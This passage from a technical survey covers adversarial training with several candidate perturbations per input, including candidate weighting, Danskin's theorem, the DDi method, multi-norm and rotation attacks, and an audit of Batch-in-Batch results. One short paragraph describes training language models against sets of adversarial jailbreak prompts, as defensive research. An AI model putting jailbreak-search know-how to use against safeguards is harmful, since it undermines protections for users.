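FreeLB was 0.4 to 2.2 points less robust than PGD training under all four attacks, and slightly more accurate on clean text. Its milder candidates may explain this pattern, although the smallest differences are within the variation between runs.

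### Weights between the average and the maximum

A softmax gives harder candidates more weight without discarding the others:

$$w_j=\frac{\exp(L_j/T)}{\sum_{l}\exp(L_l/T)}.$$

Lⱼ is the loss at candidate j, and the temperature T sets how strongly the weights favour high losses. A very large T gives the plain average, and a T close to zero gives the highest-loss rule. Robey and colleagues' variant for targeted attacks works the same way but uses the lead of the wrong class instead of the loss.

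These weights solve a small optimisation problem. They maximise the weighted loss Σ wⱼLⱼ plus T times the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. At the solution, the objective equals

$$T\,\ln\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(L_j/T),$$

which is a smooth approximation to the maximum. It exceeds the highest loss by at most T ln m.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, use a different penalty. They learn the weights by maximising

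$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_jL_j-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(w_j-\frac{1}{m}\Big)^2,$$

where γ sets the cost of moving away from equal weights. Their algorithm alternates gradient steps on the weights with steps on the perturbations. In their training experiments, the weights belong to different types of attack, but the same formula works for m candidates of one type. Unlike the softmax, it can give a weight of exactly zero.

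Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) connect the two extremes through the loss function in *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case*. For a chosen distribution of perturbations, they define the objective

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At q = 1 this objective is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. Its gradient weights each perturbation's gradient in proportion to L raised to the power q − 1. Simple random sampling estimates the objective poorly at large q because a few rare high-loss perturbations dominate it. Random candidates have the same difficulty in many dimensions. Rice and colleagues therefore use a Markov chain method that moves towards high-loss perturbations.

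For the four candidates A to D from the selection example, with losses of 0.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 2.0, the weights in per cent are:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Rice and colleagues' objective, q = 3 | 1 | 23 | 13 | 63 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 9 | 23 | 17 | 51 |
| Softmax, T = 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 95 |
| Quadratic penalty, γ = 2 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 65 |
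| Highest loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Candidate C, which every selection rule in that example dropped, now contributes between 1% and 25%. But if all four candidates come from PGD and have nearly equal losses, every method that weights by loss stays close to the plain average unless its settings are extreme. For example, a softmax with T = 0.25 gives weights that differ by only 8% when the losses differ by 0.02.

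### Learning a distribution of perturbations

Adversarial distributional training replaces the finite set of candidates with a probability distribution p over perturbations and solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big]+T\,H(p)\Big\}.$$

H(p) is the entropy of the distribution. Without this term, the attacker would do best by putting all the probability on the worst perturbation, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. If p could be any distribution, the optimal density would be proportional to exp(L/T), which extends the softmax from m candidates to the whole allowed region.

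Nobody can compute that density for a neural network, so *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* describes three approximations. The first learns a separate mean and spread for every pixel value of every image, and squashes the samples to keep them within the budget. The second trains another neural network to produce the means and spreads from the image, which avoids a new search for each image. The third feeds the image and some random numbers to a similar network, which outputs a perturbation directly. It can represent more complicated distributions, but their density has no explicit formula.

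The search in distributional training adjusts the distribution as a whole instead of running separate attacks as Batch-in-Batch does, and the entropy term favors spread-out samples. The trainer can then draw as many candidates from the learned distribution as the available compute allows.

### Danskin's theorem

The methods so far use several candidates to reduce noise or smooth the objective. The min-max problem itself gives another reason to use several, because an update at one worst-case perturbation may not lower the worst-case loss.

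For one input, write g(θ, δ) for the loss at perturbation δ and φ(θ) for its maximum over the allowed set. Danskin's theorem, from 1966, describes how φ changes when the weights move a short distance in direction h:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta).$$

S*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum loss at the current weights. The theorem requires g to have a continuous gradient in θ and the allowed set to be compact, which here means closed and bounded. If only one perturbation reaches the maximum, φ has an ordinary gradient at θ, equal to the weight gradient at that perturbation. A small step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

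Mądry and colleagues went further in an appendix, stating as a corollary that the negative gradient at any maximiser is a descent direction for φ, as long as it isn't zero, even if there are other maximisers. In their proof, they take h to be the gradient itself, use the theorem to show that φ rises in that direction, and conclude that φ must fall in the opposite one.

That conclusion holds for functions with an ordinary gradient, but not in general. The derivative in Danskin's theorem is one-sided, and where several perturbations tie for the highest loss, φ can have a kink and increase both along a direction and along its opposite. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in which a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example increases the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

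*Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a set of lecture slides by a co-author of that paper, uses a one-dimensional example. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the descent step goes left, which raises |θ|. This refutes the corollary, but θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could have lowered φ.

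### Two equally bad candidates

A better step is available in the following example. Suppose a model has two weights, and two candidates for one image tie for the highest loss. Their weight gradients are g₁ = (1, 2) and g₂ = (1, −2). Assume both losses are linear in the weights, and let λ be the learning rate.

A step against g₁ changes the weights by −λ(1, 2). The loss at the first candidate falls by λ(1·1 + 2·2) = 5λ, but the loss at the second rises by −λ(1·1 − 2·2) = 3λ. The worst-case loss therefore rises by 3λ, and a smaller learning rate reduces this rise without eliminating it. By symmetry, a step against g₂ raises the loss at the first candidate by 3λ.

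A convex combination of the gradients is a weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Here, every convex combination has the form (1, 4w − 2), where w is the weight of g₁. The shortest is (1, 0), at w = ½, and a step against it lowers both losses by λ.

Here the shortest combination is also the plain average, but only because of the symmetry. Suppose three of four attacks find the first candidate and the fourth finds the second. The average gradient is then (1, 1), and a step against it lowers the first loss by 3λ but raises the second by λ. The shortest combination is still (1, 0), because duplicates add no new combinations.

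The result holds for any number of gradients. If d is the shortest convex combination of g₁, …, gₘ, then

$$d^\top g_j\ge\lVert d\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{for every } j.$$

Otherwise, moving d slightly towards the gradient that violates this condition would give a shorter combination. Therefore, to first order, a step against d lowers the loss at every candidate by at least λ‖d‖². No other direction guarantees a larger decrease for a step of the same length. If d is zero, no direction lowers all the losses to first order.

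### The Danskin's Descent Direction algorithm

Latorre and colleagues turned this into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). As Raina and colleagues describe the procedure, each update has four steps:

1. Run PGD m times from different starting points on the whole batch, which gives m attacked versions of the batch.
2. Compute the weight gradient of the average loss for each version, and place the m gradients in the columns of a matrix G.
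3. Find the nonnegative weights w that sum to 1 and minimise ‖Gw‖².
4. Divide Gw by its length and pass the result to the optimiser as the gradient.

The third step is a small problem even for a large network. Since ‖Gw‖² = wᵀ(GᵀG)w, the solver needs only the m × m table of inner products between the gradients. For two gradients, a direct formula gives g₁ the weight (g₂ − g₁)ᵀg₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², clipped to the range [0, 1].

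DDi gives one weight to each version of the batch rather than to each candidate of each image. But the worst case for a batch may combine the second candidate of one image with the first of another. With 128 images and two candidates each, there are 2¹²⁸ such combinations, and DDi compares only two of them, so it can miss one whose loss rises.

DDi also relies on candidates with losses close to the maximum, because the shortest combination tends to favour short gradients, and easy candidates have short ones. Suppose a hard candidate has the gradient (1, 2) and an easy one has (0.1, 0). The shortest combination puts all its weight on the easy candidate. Dividing by length then gives a full-size step along (1, 0), which reduces the hard candidate's loss less than half as fast as a step along its own gradient would. PGD candidates with tightly clustered losses mostly avoid this problem, but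 single-step candidates may not. A softmax would give the easy candidate little weight.

Dividing the combined gradient by its length also removes information about how much the candidates' gradients agree. When they nearly cancel, the combined gradient is short, but DDi still takes a full step. A later test on text classifiers traced extreme overconfidence to this division rather than to the use of several candidates.

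### Results on CIFAR-10

Latorre and colleagues found that in networks that fit the theory, with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, robust accuracy rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. DDi also gave better update directions on a small synthetic problem.

They then tested settings the theory does not cover. Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* shows training curves over 200 epochs with batch normalisation, momentum and ReLU restored. ReLU, the standard activation function, has a kink because it sets negative values to zero. Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training still performs better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why. Most image classifiers in research on adversarial training, including the usual ResNets, have both, so DDi's advantage is limited to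 networks that practitioners seldom use.

DDi differs from PGD training in how many candidates it uses, how it combines their gradients, and its normalised step. Two runs would separate these effects, one with the plain average of the same PGD candidates' gradients and one with single-candidate PGD and a normalised step.

### How much the failed corollary matters

Training tends to move towards ties between candidates, so the counterexample matters even though exact ties are rare at randomly chosen weights. Updates lower the loss of the current worst candidate until another one is equally bad, just as gradient descent on |θ| moves towards the kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will never land exactly on ReLU's kinks, but a similar argument about ties would overlook this movement towards them.

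Near-ties are enough to cause a problem at a finite learning rate. In the two-weight example, if the first candidate's loss is higher than the second's by Δ, a step against g₁ lowers the maximum only if λ is below Δ/3. Near-ties seem to be normal. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, the runs ended at distant points with similar losses, and Cevher's slides show the same pattern. Theoretical work often avoids the problem by assumption. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), for example, assumes that every input has a unique worst perturbation and leaves inputs with several to future research.

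The theorem also requires a maximum, which PGD may not find. Mądry and colleagues suggest restricting the allowed set to a region in which the perturbation found is the worst one. The update then makes progress within that region, but it may not make progress against perturbations elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses an earlier generalisation of Danskin's theorem that covers losses with kinks. It warns that a suboptimal perturbation can give a zero gradient where the true problem's gradient is not zero, so that training stops making progress. Combining several poor candidates does not solve this. In distributional training, the set of distributions may not be compact, so the paper that introduced the method makes additional assumptions to justify its updates.

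Cevher remarks, however, that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The two-weight example suggests why. After a step against g₁, the second candidate has the higher loss, so the next attack finds it and the next step goes against g₂. Together, the two steps change the weights by −λ(2, 0) and lower both losses by 2λ, as two steps against (1, 0) would. The worst-case loss rises temporarily, but single-candidate training still combines the gradients, over successive updates instead of within one.

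In real training, the same image returns only after a full epoch, which is 391 updates for CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Other images may supply similar corrections in the meantime. A high learning rate makes the temporary rises in the loss larger, and lowering the rate late in training, as is usual, makes them smaller. Subgradient methods on convex problems likewise can converge to the minimum even though single steps sometimes raise the loss. Neural networks are not convex, so this comparison explains why training on a single candidate can work but does not prove that it always will.

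Averaging over time fails when the gradients for different goals keep conflicting. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue et al., 2025) studies this problem in training that combines the gradient on clean images with the gradient on attacked ones. It replaces the usual weighted average with a projection that accounts for the angle between the two gradients. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the projection improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. The conflict between accuracy and robustness persists throughout training, whereas two PGD candidates for the same image usually train the model to make the same prediction under slightly different noise.

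## Candidates of different kinds: rotations, several norms and text

PGD restarts on an adversarially trained model usually end at nearly equal losses, so choosing among them gains little. The choice matters more when no single gradient attack can search all the changes an attacker might make. For example, a model may classify an image correctly after a faint change to every pixel but misclassify it after a rotation or a strong change to a few pixels.

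### Rotations and translations

Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width in each direction, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. An angle and two shifts therefore define each candidate. Interpolating between pixels makes the loss differentiable in these three numbers, so PGD can search over them.

PGD is poor at finding the rotations and shifts that most reduce accuracy. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.62% clean accuracy, 200 PGD steps reduced accuracy to 62.69%. Taking the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 20.13%, and a grid search over 775 combinations (31 angles and five shifts along each axis) reduced it to 2.80%. On an ImageNet model trained with random rotations and shifts, accuracy was 66.05% under PGD, no lower than on clean images (65.96%), while the grid search reduced it to 32.90%.

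Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift to find out why. The loss had many low local maxima, where a gradient search gets stuck, and on MNIST it also had large flat regions that give the search no direction. They suspect that searching over so few dimensions makes this worse.

Random sampling avoids the problem and works well when many transformations fool the model. For a significant share of images, at least 20% of the grid points fooled it, so ten random draws have at least an 89% chance of finding an error on such an image.

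Worst-of-10 training applies the highest-loss rule to ten random transformations of each image. Ordinary augmentation, which uses one random transformation per image, is the single-candidate baseline. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Training | Clean images | One random transformation | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | One random candidate | 90.02 | 90.92 | 58.90 |
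| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.34 | 92.35 | 69.17 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet | One random candidate | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 |

Training on the worst of ten candidates instead of one random candidate raised accuracy under grid search by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. These gains are far larger than those from extra random starts in pixel space. Clean accuracy also rose compared with ordinary augmentation. On MNIST, accuracy under grid search was already 95.79% with one random candidate and rose to 97.32% with the worst of ten.

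*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) repeated the comparison with the number of weight updates and the number of original images in each update held fixed. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under grid search rose from 58.29% with one candidate to 71.17% with ten. The grid slightly overstates robustness. In a further test of worst-of-10 training, a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy from 70.35% to 68.28%.

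They also offer an explanation for the good clean accuracy. They prove that if every allowed version of an image has the same correct label, the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. The proof assumes unlimited data and a flexible enough model, so it shows that the two goals are compatible but does not guarantee an improvement in practice.

Adding more candidates soon stops helping much. Yang and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions for an image and for its transformed version. With this penalty, accuracy under grid search was 73.4% when training used one random candidate, 77.3% with the worst of ten and 77.5% with the worst of 20. Training with the penalty and one candidate also did better than training with the worst of ten and no penalty (71.2%), so adding the penalty first improves accuracy more than adding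 nine candidates, with less computation.

Gradient search worked much better for training than for testing. Yang and colleagues trained on candidates from five PGD steps over the angle and shifts, starting from a random transformation. The resulting CIFAR-10 model had 69.74% accuracy when tested with grid search, close to the 71.17% from worst-of-10 training. When tested with the same PGD attack, its accuracy was still 89.87%. When they penalised differences in the logits, training with PGD did better than training with the worst of 20 random transformations (77.80% against 76.78%).

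Engstrom and colleagues had expected that a more reliable search for the worst transformation would improve training. These results make that less certain, because training worked about as well with a search that misses most errors when used for testing. This may be because PGD starts from new random points in every epoch and so reaches many different local maxima over a training run.

### One attack for each norm

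Training against small pixel changes does not protect against rotations. Engstrom and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 model trained with ordinary PGD had only 6.02% accuracy under grid search. The same problem arises between different ways of measuring pixel changes. Researchers mainly use three, called norms:

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation.
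- The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

Common budgets for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, are 8/255 for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. None of the three allowed regions contains another. For example, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ budget but gives an $\ell_1$ norm of about 96, eight times the $\ell_1$ budget. Changing 12 values from 0 to 1 uses exactly the $\ell_1$ budget, but each change is more than 30 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

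Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, run one attack per type of perturbation on every training image. Let Aₖ(x) be the result of attack k and m the number of types. Their "max" strategy trains on the candidate with the highest loss, and their "avg" strategy on the average over all candidates:

$$\text{max:}\;\; \max_{1\le k\le m} L\big(\theta,\,A_k(x),\,y\big),\qquad \text{avg:}\;\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} L\big(\theta,\,A_k(x),\,y\big).$$

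These formulas are the same as the highest-loss rule and the plain average used for copies of one attack, except that the candidates come from different allowed regions. The max strategy trains the model against an attacker who picks the most harmful perturbation type for each image. The avg strategy lowers the average loss over the types, so a model can have a low average loss and still be weak against one type.

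The corresponding test measure is union accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under all the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Under $\ell_1$ attacks | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
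| $\ell_\infty$ only | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| $\ell_1$ only | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Avg | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Max | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Max beat the better single-norm model by 8 points. The gain was much larger for $\ell_\infty$ attacks combined with rotations and shifts. Union accuracy was 8.7% after training on $\ell_\infty$ candidates only, 0.0% after training on rotations and shifts only, 65.2% with avg and 65.7% with max. The standard error is about 1.5 points with the 1,000 test images used, so the small differences between max and avg are not reliable.

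Neither strategy matched the specialised models on their own attacks. If a model could gain robustness to one type without losing robustness to the other, union accuracy could reach 66.2%, the lower of the two specialised results in the table. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple classification task in which this trade-off is unavoidable. One feature agrees with the label most of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A small $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can reverse all the weak correlations at once but cannot flip the strong feature, whereas a small $\ell_1$ perturbation can flip the strong feature but is too small in total to reverse the rest. They prove that, for suitable budgets, no classifier has an average error below 50% over the two attacks. Real images need not behave this way, but the example shows how a model can fail to resist both types even with perfect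 candidates.

### When the candidates themselves are weak

Comparing candidates does not help if the attacks miss the harmful perturbations, as happened when Tramèr and Boneh trained on MNIST with all three norms. The max model reached a union accuracy of 52.4% and the avg model 49.9%, although models trained on a single norm each reached at least 71.8% against attacks in that norm.

They traced part of the failure to the network's first layer, which had learned filters that output zero until a pixel value exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack cannot activate these filters. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can push a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient through the filters is zero until a pixel crosses that threshold, so PGD missed errors that gradient-free attacks found.

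This is gradient masking in a model trained with PGD. The max strategy cannot correct the masking, because it compares only the candidates that the attacks have found. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, which would take a lot of compute.

An attacker can also mix types of change. Tramèr and Boneh tested the max models with attacks that use part of the allowed change on one type and the rest on another. On CIFAR-10, mixing $\ell_\infty$ changes with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, while mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes reduced it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The smaller drop is consistent with their proof that, against a linear classifier, mixing two norms is no stronger than using the better one alone. This limit does not hold for rotations, so a trainer who expects mixed attacks may need mixed candidates.

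### Choosing the norm at every attack step

The max strategy completes three separate attacks before it compares them. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, compare the norms at every step of a single attack instead. Their method, multi steepest descent, starts from δ = 0 and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
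2. Take one trial step for each norm, and project each result back into the budget for that norm. The $\ell_\infty$ step uses the sign of the gradient, the $\ell_2$ step rescales the gradient to a fixed length, and the $\ell_1$ step changes only a few pixel values with large gradient entries.
3. Keep the trial perturbation with the highest loss and discard the others.

If $v_p$ is the trial step for norm p and $\Pi_p$ the projection into its budget, one round is

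$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\big[\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big],\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}} L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_p^{t+1},\,y\big).$$

The three candidates in each round share a gradient, and the model trains only on the final perturbation. This is meant to let a step for one norm help the search in another, which cannot happen when the attacks run separately.

With CIFAR-10's budgets, switching norms is probably useful only at the beginning of the 50-step search. Maini and colleagues use an $\ell_\infty$ step of 0.003. One such step on all 3,072 values gives an $\ell_1$ norm of 9.2, which is within the $\ell_1$ budget of 12, but two steps give 18.4, which exceeds it. A perturbation that uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 everywhere has an $\ell_1$ norm of 92. Switching to $\ell_1$ at that point would require a projection that removes most of the perturbation. That would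 usually lower the loss, so the method would stay with $\ell_\infty$.

Maini and colleagues trained a PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with a broad set of attacks, most with ten restarts. Union accuracy was 47.0% with multi steepest descent, 40.6% with avg and 34.9% with max. The best model trained on a single norm reached 27.5%. On MNIST, multi steepest descent reached 58.4%, max 42.1% and avg 34.9%.

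They report three problems with the simple strategies:

- The order of max and avg depends on the dataset. Max was better on MNIST by 7 points and worse on CIFAR-10 by 6.
- Results are sensitive to the attack step sizes. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings they tried for max gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the settings for multi steepest descent gave more than 50%.
- One norm tends to dominate. To get their best max and avg models, they had to enlarge the $\ell_1$ budget during training on MNIST and shrink the $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10. They also stopped max training on MNIST after four epochs, because longer training favoured $\ell_\infty$ robustness.

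Maini and colleagues had a smaller lead under Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 conditions, which used two norms and a larger network. They reached 63.2%, compared with the 61.1% Tramèr and Boneh had reported for max.

### What comparing the norms adds

The lead disappeared in a later comparison. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same type of network with each method and tested it with the two self-adjusting versions of PGD from AutoAttack. They included two methods that generate only one candidate per image. Stochastic adversarial training picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. Their own method, extreme norm adversarial training, picks only between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. The table gives union accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with nearly identical budgets in the two studies:

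| Training | Candidates per image | Maini and colleagues | Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 1 | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| Random choice of three norms | 1 | not tested | 40.4 |
| Random choice of $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | not tested | 42.4 |
| Avg | 3 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Max | 3 | 34.9 | 44.0 |
| Multi steepest descent | 3 at every step | 47.0 | 43.9 |

Max improved by 9 points between the studies, even though the later tests were stronger. Most of the gain seems to come from $\ell_1$ robustness, which rose from 39.4% to 48.6%. A better $\ell_1$ attack during training would explain this. In that case, the weakness Maini and colleagues found was in how they generated max's candidates, not in comparing them at the end.

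Much of the gain comes from variety alone, as the one-candidate methods show. A random choice among three norms raised union accuracy from 6.3% to 40.4% without comparing candidates. Averaging all three candidates did no better (40.1%), as expected, since averaging only makes the updates less noisy. Taking the maximum added 3.6 points over the random choice among three norms, but only 1.6 points over a random choice between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, and it took about three times as long to train as the latter.

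Croce and Hein leave out the $\ell_2$ candidate because robustness to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can make it redundant. A linear classifier that resists every perturbation in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ regions also resists every weighted average of them. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, these averages include all perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to about 0.6, which covers the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Neural networks are not linear, but Croce and Hein found that the networks' $\ell_2$ robustness roughly followed this rule.

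The shortcut fails when the $\ell_2$ budget is larger. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) raised that budget to 1.5 and left the other two unchanged. Union accuracy was 25.5% with the random choice between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ and 35.6% with max, which still trained on $\ell_2$ candidates. Comparing all the norms is therefore more useful when the trainer does not know in advance which one the model will be least robust to.

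Jiang and Singh's own method compares candidates from the two norms with the largest allowed regions and keeps the one with the higher loss. On images where the model resists the first attack, the method also penalises differences between the model's predictions for the two candidates. It then mixes in part of the weight update from ordinary training. With the usual budgets, it reached 44.6%, against 44.0% for max, a difference within the variation between runs. At the larger $\ell_2$ budget, it reached 37.1%. As with rotations, a penalty can use information from a candidate that the highest-loss rule would discard.

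Variety also helps against attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested larger networks on eight such attacks, including patches, artificial fog and changes to a few pixels. The best model trained on one norm classified 8.6% of images correctly under all eight. Max reached 15.3%, and the random choice between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ reached 15.9%, so comparing candidates gave no additional benefit here.

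Running every attack on every image becomes impractical as the number of attack types grows. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks: one for each of the three norms, one based on human perception, and 17 visible alterations such as snow, blur and colour shifts. It uses bandit optimisation, a family of methods that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results which choices work well. Adding attack types can also create more conflict between training objectives. *TaFD* (2026) argues that resisting small pixel changes conflicts with ignoring large visible alterations.

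### Word substitutions and prompts

In text, the candidates are versions of a sentence with some words replaced. If each of 20 words can stay or be replaced by one of five synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. An attack can search greedily by trying all the synonyms at one position, keeping the most harmful one and moving to the next position. One pass over the sentence then takes 100 evaluations of the model, or about 50 times the computation of an ordinary weight update if a forward and a backward pass take the same computation. Drawing ten random versions takes less computation, but covers far less of the possibilities than ten draws of a rotation angle and two shifts.

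FreeLB avoids the search by perturbing word embeddings. A perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any actual word, so the candidates may differ from what an attacker can write. This may be one reason FreeLB improves robustness only modestly.

For a language model that should refuse harmful requests, the candidates are several adversarial prompts for the same request. The highest-loss rule trains on the prompt that brings the model closest to complying, while a filter like GS keeps every prompt that succeeds. Checking whether a prompt succeeds requires generating and judging a whole answer, which takes much more computation than classifying an image. Scoring the probability of one fixed harmful answer takes less computation, but can miss prompts that lead to a different harmful answer.

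## Robustness gains measured for Batch-in-Batch

Wu and colleagues made the main direct comparison of training on one candidate with training on several from the same attack. They trained image classifiers with ordinary N-FGSM or PGD-10, then trained the same networks with Batch-in-Batch, using each of three selection rules. GS keeps every candidate that fools the model. BG also keeps clean images that the model misclassifies. CP keeps one candidate per image, the smallest that succeeds. With GS, robust accuracy rose sharply on SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), rose by a few points on CIFAR-10, and usually fell on CIFAR-100.

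### Design of the comparison

On each dataset, Wu and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 and the larger WideResNet28-10. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 10/255 on SVHN and from 2/255 to 16/255 on the other two datasets. Wu and colleagues took most training settings from Kim and colleagues but cut training from 200 epochs to 75 to save computation. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell tenfold at epochs 28 and 56. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, averaged over three random seeds.

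For each run, the Batch-in-Batch paper reports the highest robust accuracy reached on the test set and the clean accuracy at the same checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint on the test images makes every method look slightly better than it would on new images. It also favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates more from epoch to epoch.

The evaluation may have used only part of each test set. Nearly every percentage in the main table matches a whole number of images out of 1,024 or 1,280, which would be 8 or 10 batches of 128. For example, 55.37% is 567 out of 1,024, and 42.03% is 538 out of 1,280. The paper doesn't mention using a subset, and the full CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. With so few images, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The reported standard deviations would not include this error if every seed used the same images.

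The 2024 version of the paper also does not state which m produced the main table. The abstract of the journal version, which Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, repeats the largest gain without giving m. They use four candidates per image to measure how much the losses vary, but the main table may use a different number. All runs lasted the same number of epochs, so the Batch-in-Batch runs computed m times as many attacks as the baselines. The Batch-in-Batch runs also used Latin hypercube starts instead of the baselines' uniform ones, but this had only a minor effect in the ablation.

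### Results at a budget of 8/255

These are the results for WideResNet28-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, one candidate | 77.15 / 44.82 | 91.48 / 42.03 | 48.75 / 23.75 |
| N-FGSM with CP | 79.22 / 43.91 | 89.84 / 42.56 | 49.02 / 24.32 |
| N-FGSM with GS | 76.09 / 47.11 | 90.16 / 55.37 | 51.66 / 23.14 |
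| N-FGSM with BG | 79.14 / 46.72 | 94.37 / 51.48 | 53.71 / 21.39 |
| PGD-10, one candidate | 77.89 / 46.33 | 92.58 / 51.64 | 51.48 / 25.23 |
| PGD-10 with CP | 78.61 / 46.39 | 91.72 / 50.78 | 50.47 / 25.76 |
| PGD-10 with GS | 76.56 / 49.61 | 91.33 / 59.38 | 50.31 / 23.44 |
| PGD-10 with BG | 77.54 / 48.34 | 91.61 / 60.08 | 52.03 / 22.27 |

With N-FGSM, GS raised robust accuracy by 13.3 points on SVHN and 2.3 on CIFAR-10. With PGD-10, it raised robust accuracy by 7.7 points on SVHN and 3.3 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.3 points in these four comparisons. On CIFAR-100, GS lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points with N-FGSM and 1.8 with PGD-10.

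On this network, N-FGSM with GS was more robust than single-candidate PGD-10 on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, even though each N-FGSM candidate needs one attack gradient instead of ten. On PreActResNet18, it was less robust than PGD-10 on both datasets, with 48.24% against 48.44% on CIFAR-10 and 51.07% against 53.06% on SVHN.

CP changed robust accuracy by less than one point in every cell, and two of the six changes were negative. Differences this small could come from the seeds or from the choice of test images.

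BG is meant to give up some robustness for better accuracy on clean images. Its clean accuracy was 0.3 to 4.2 points higher than that of GS in all six cases, while its robust accuracy was 0.4 to 3.9 points lower in five of them. The exception was PGD-10 on SVHN, where BG had the highest robust accuracy of any method.

The tradeoff can leave BG less robust than training on one candidate. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was below the baseline at every budget, with both networks and both attacks. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18 and N-FGSM, it was below the baseline at seven of the eight budgets, including by 3.8 points at 2/255.

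### The 13-point gain on SVHN

The abstract gives the improvement on SVHN at 8/255 as "over a 13% improvement", meaning 13 percentage points. With the smaller network, the same comparison gives a gain of about 7 points, from 44.14% to 51.07%. These are the gains from GS on SVHN at all the budgets tested, in percentage points:

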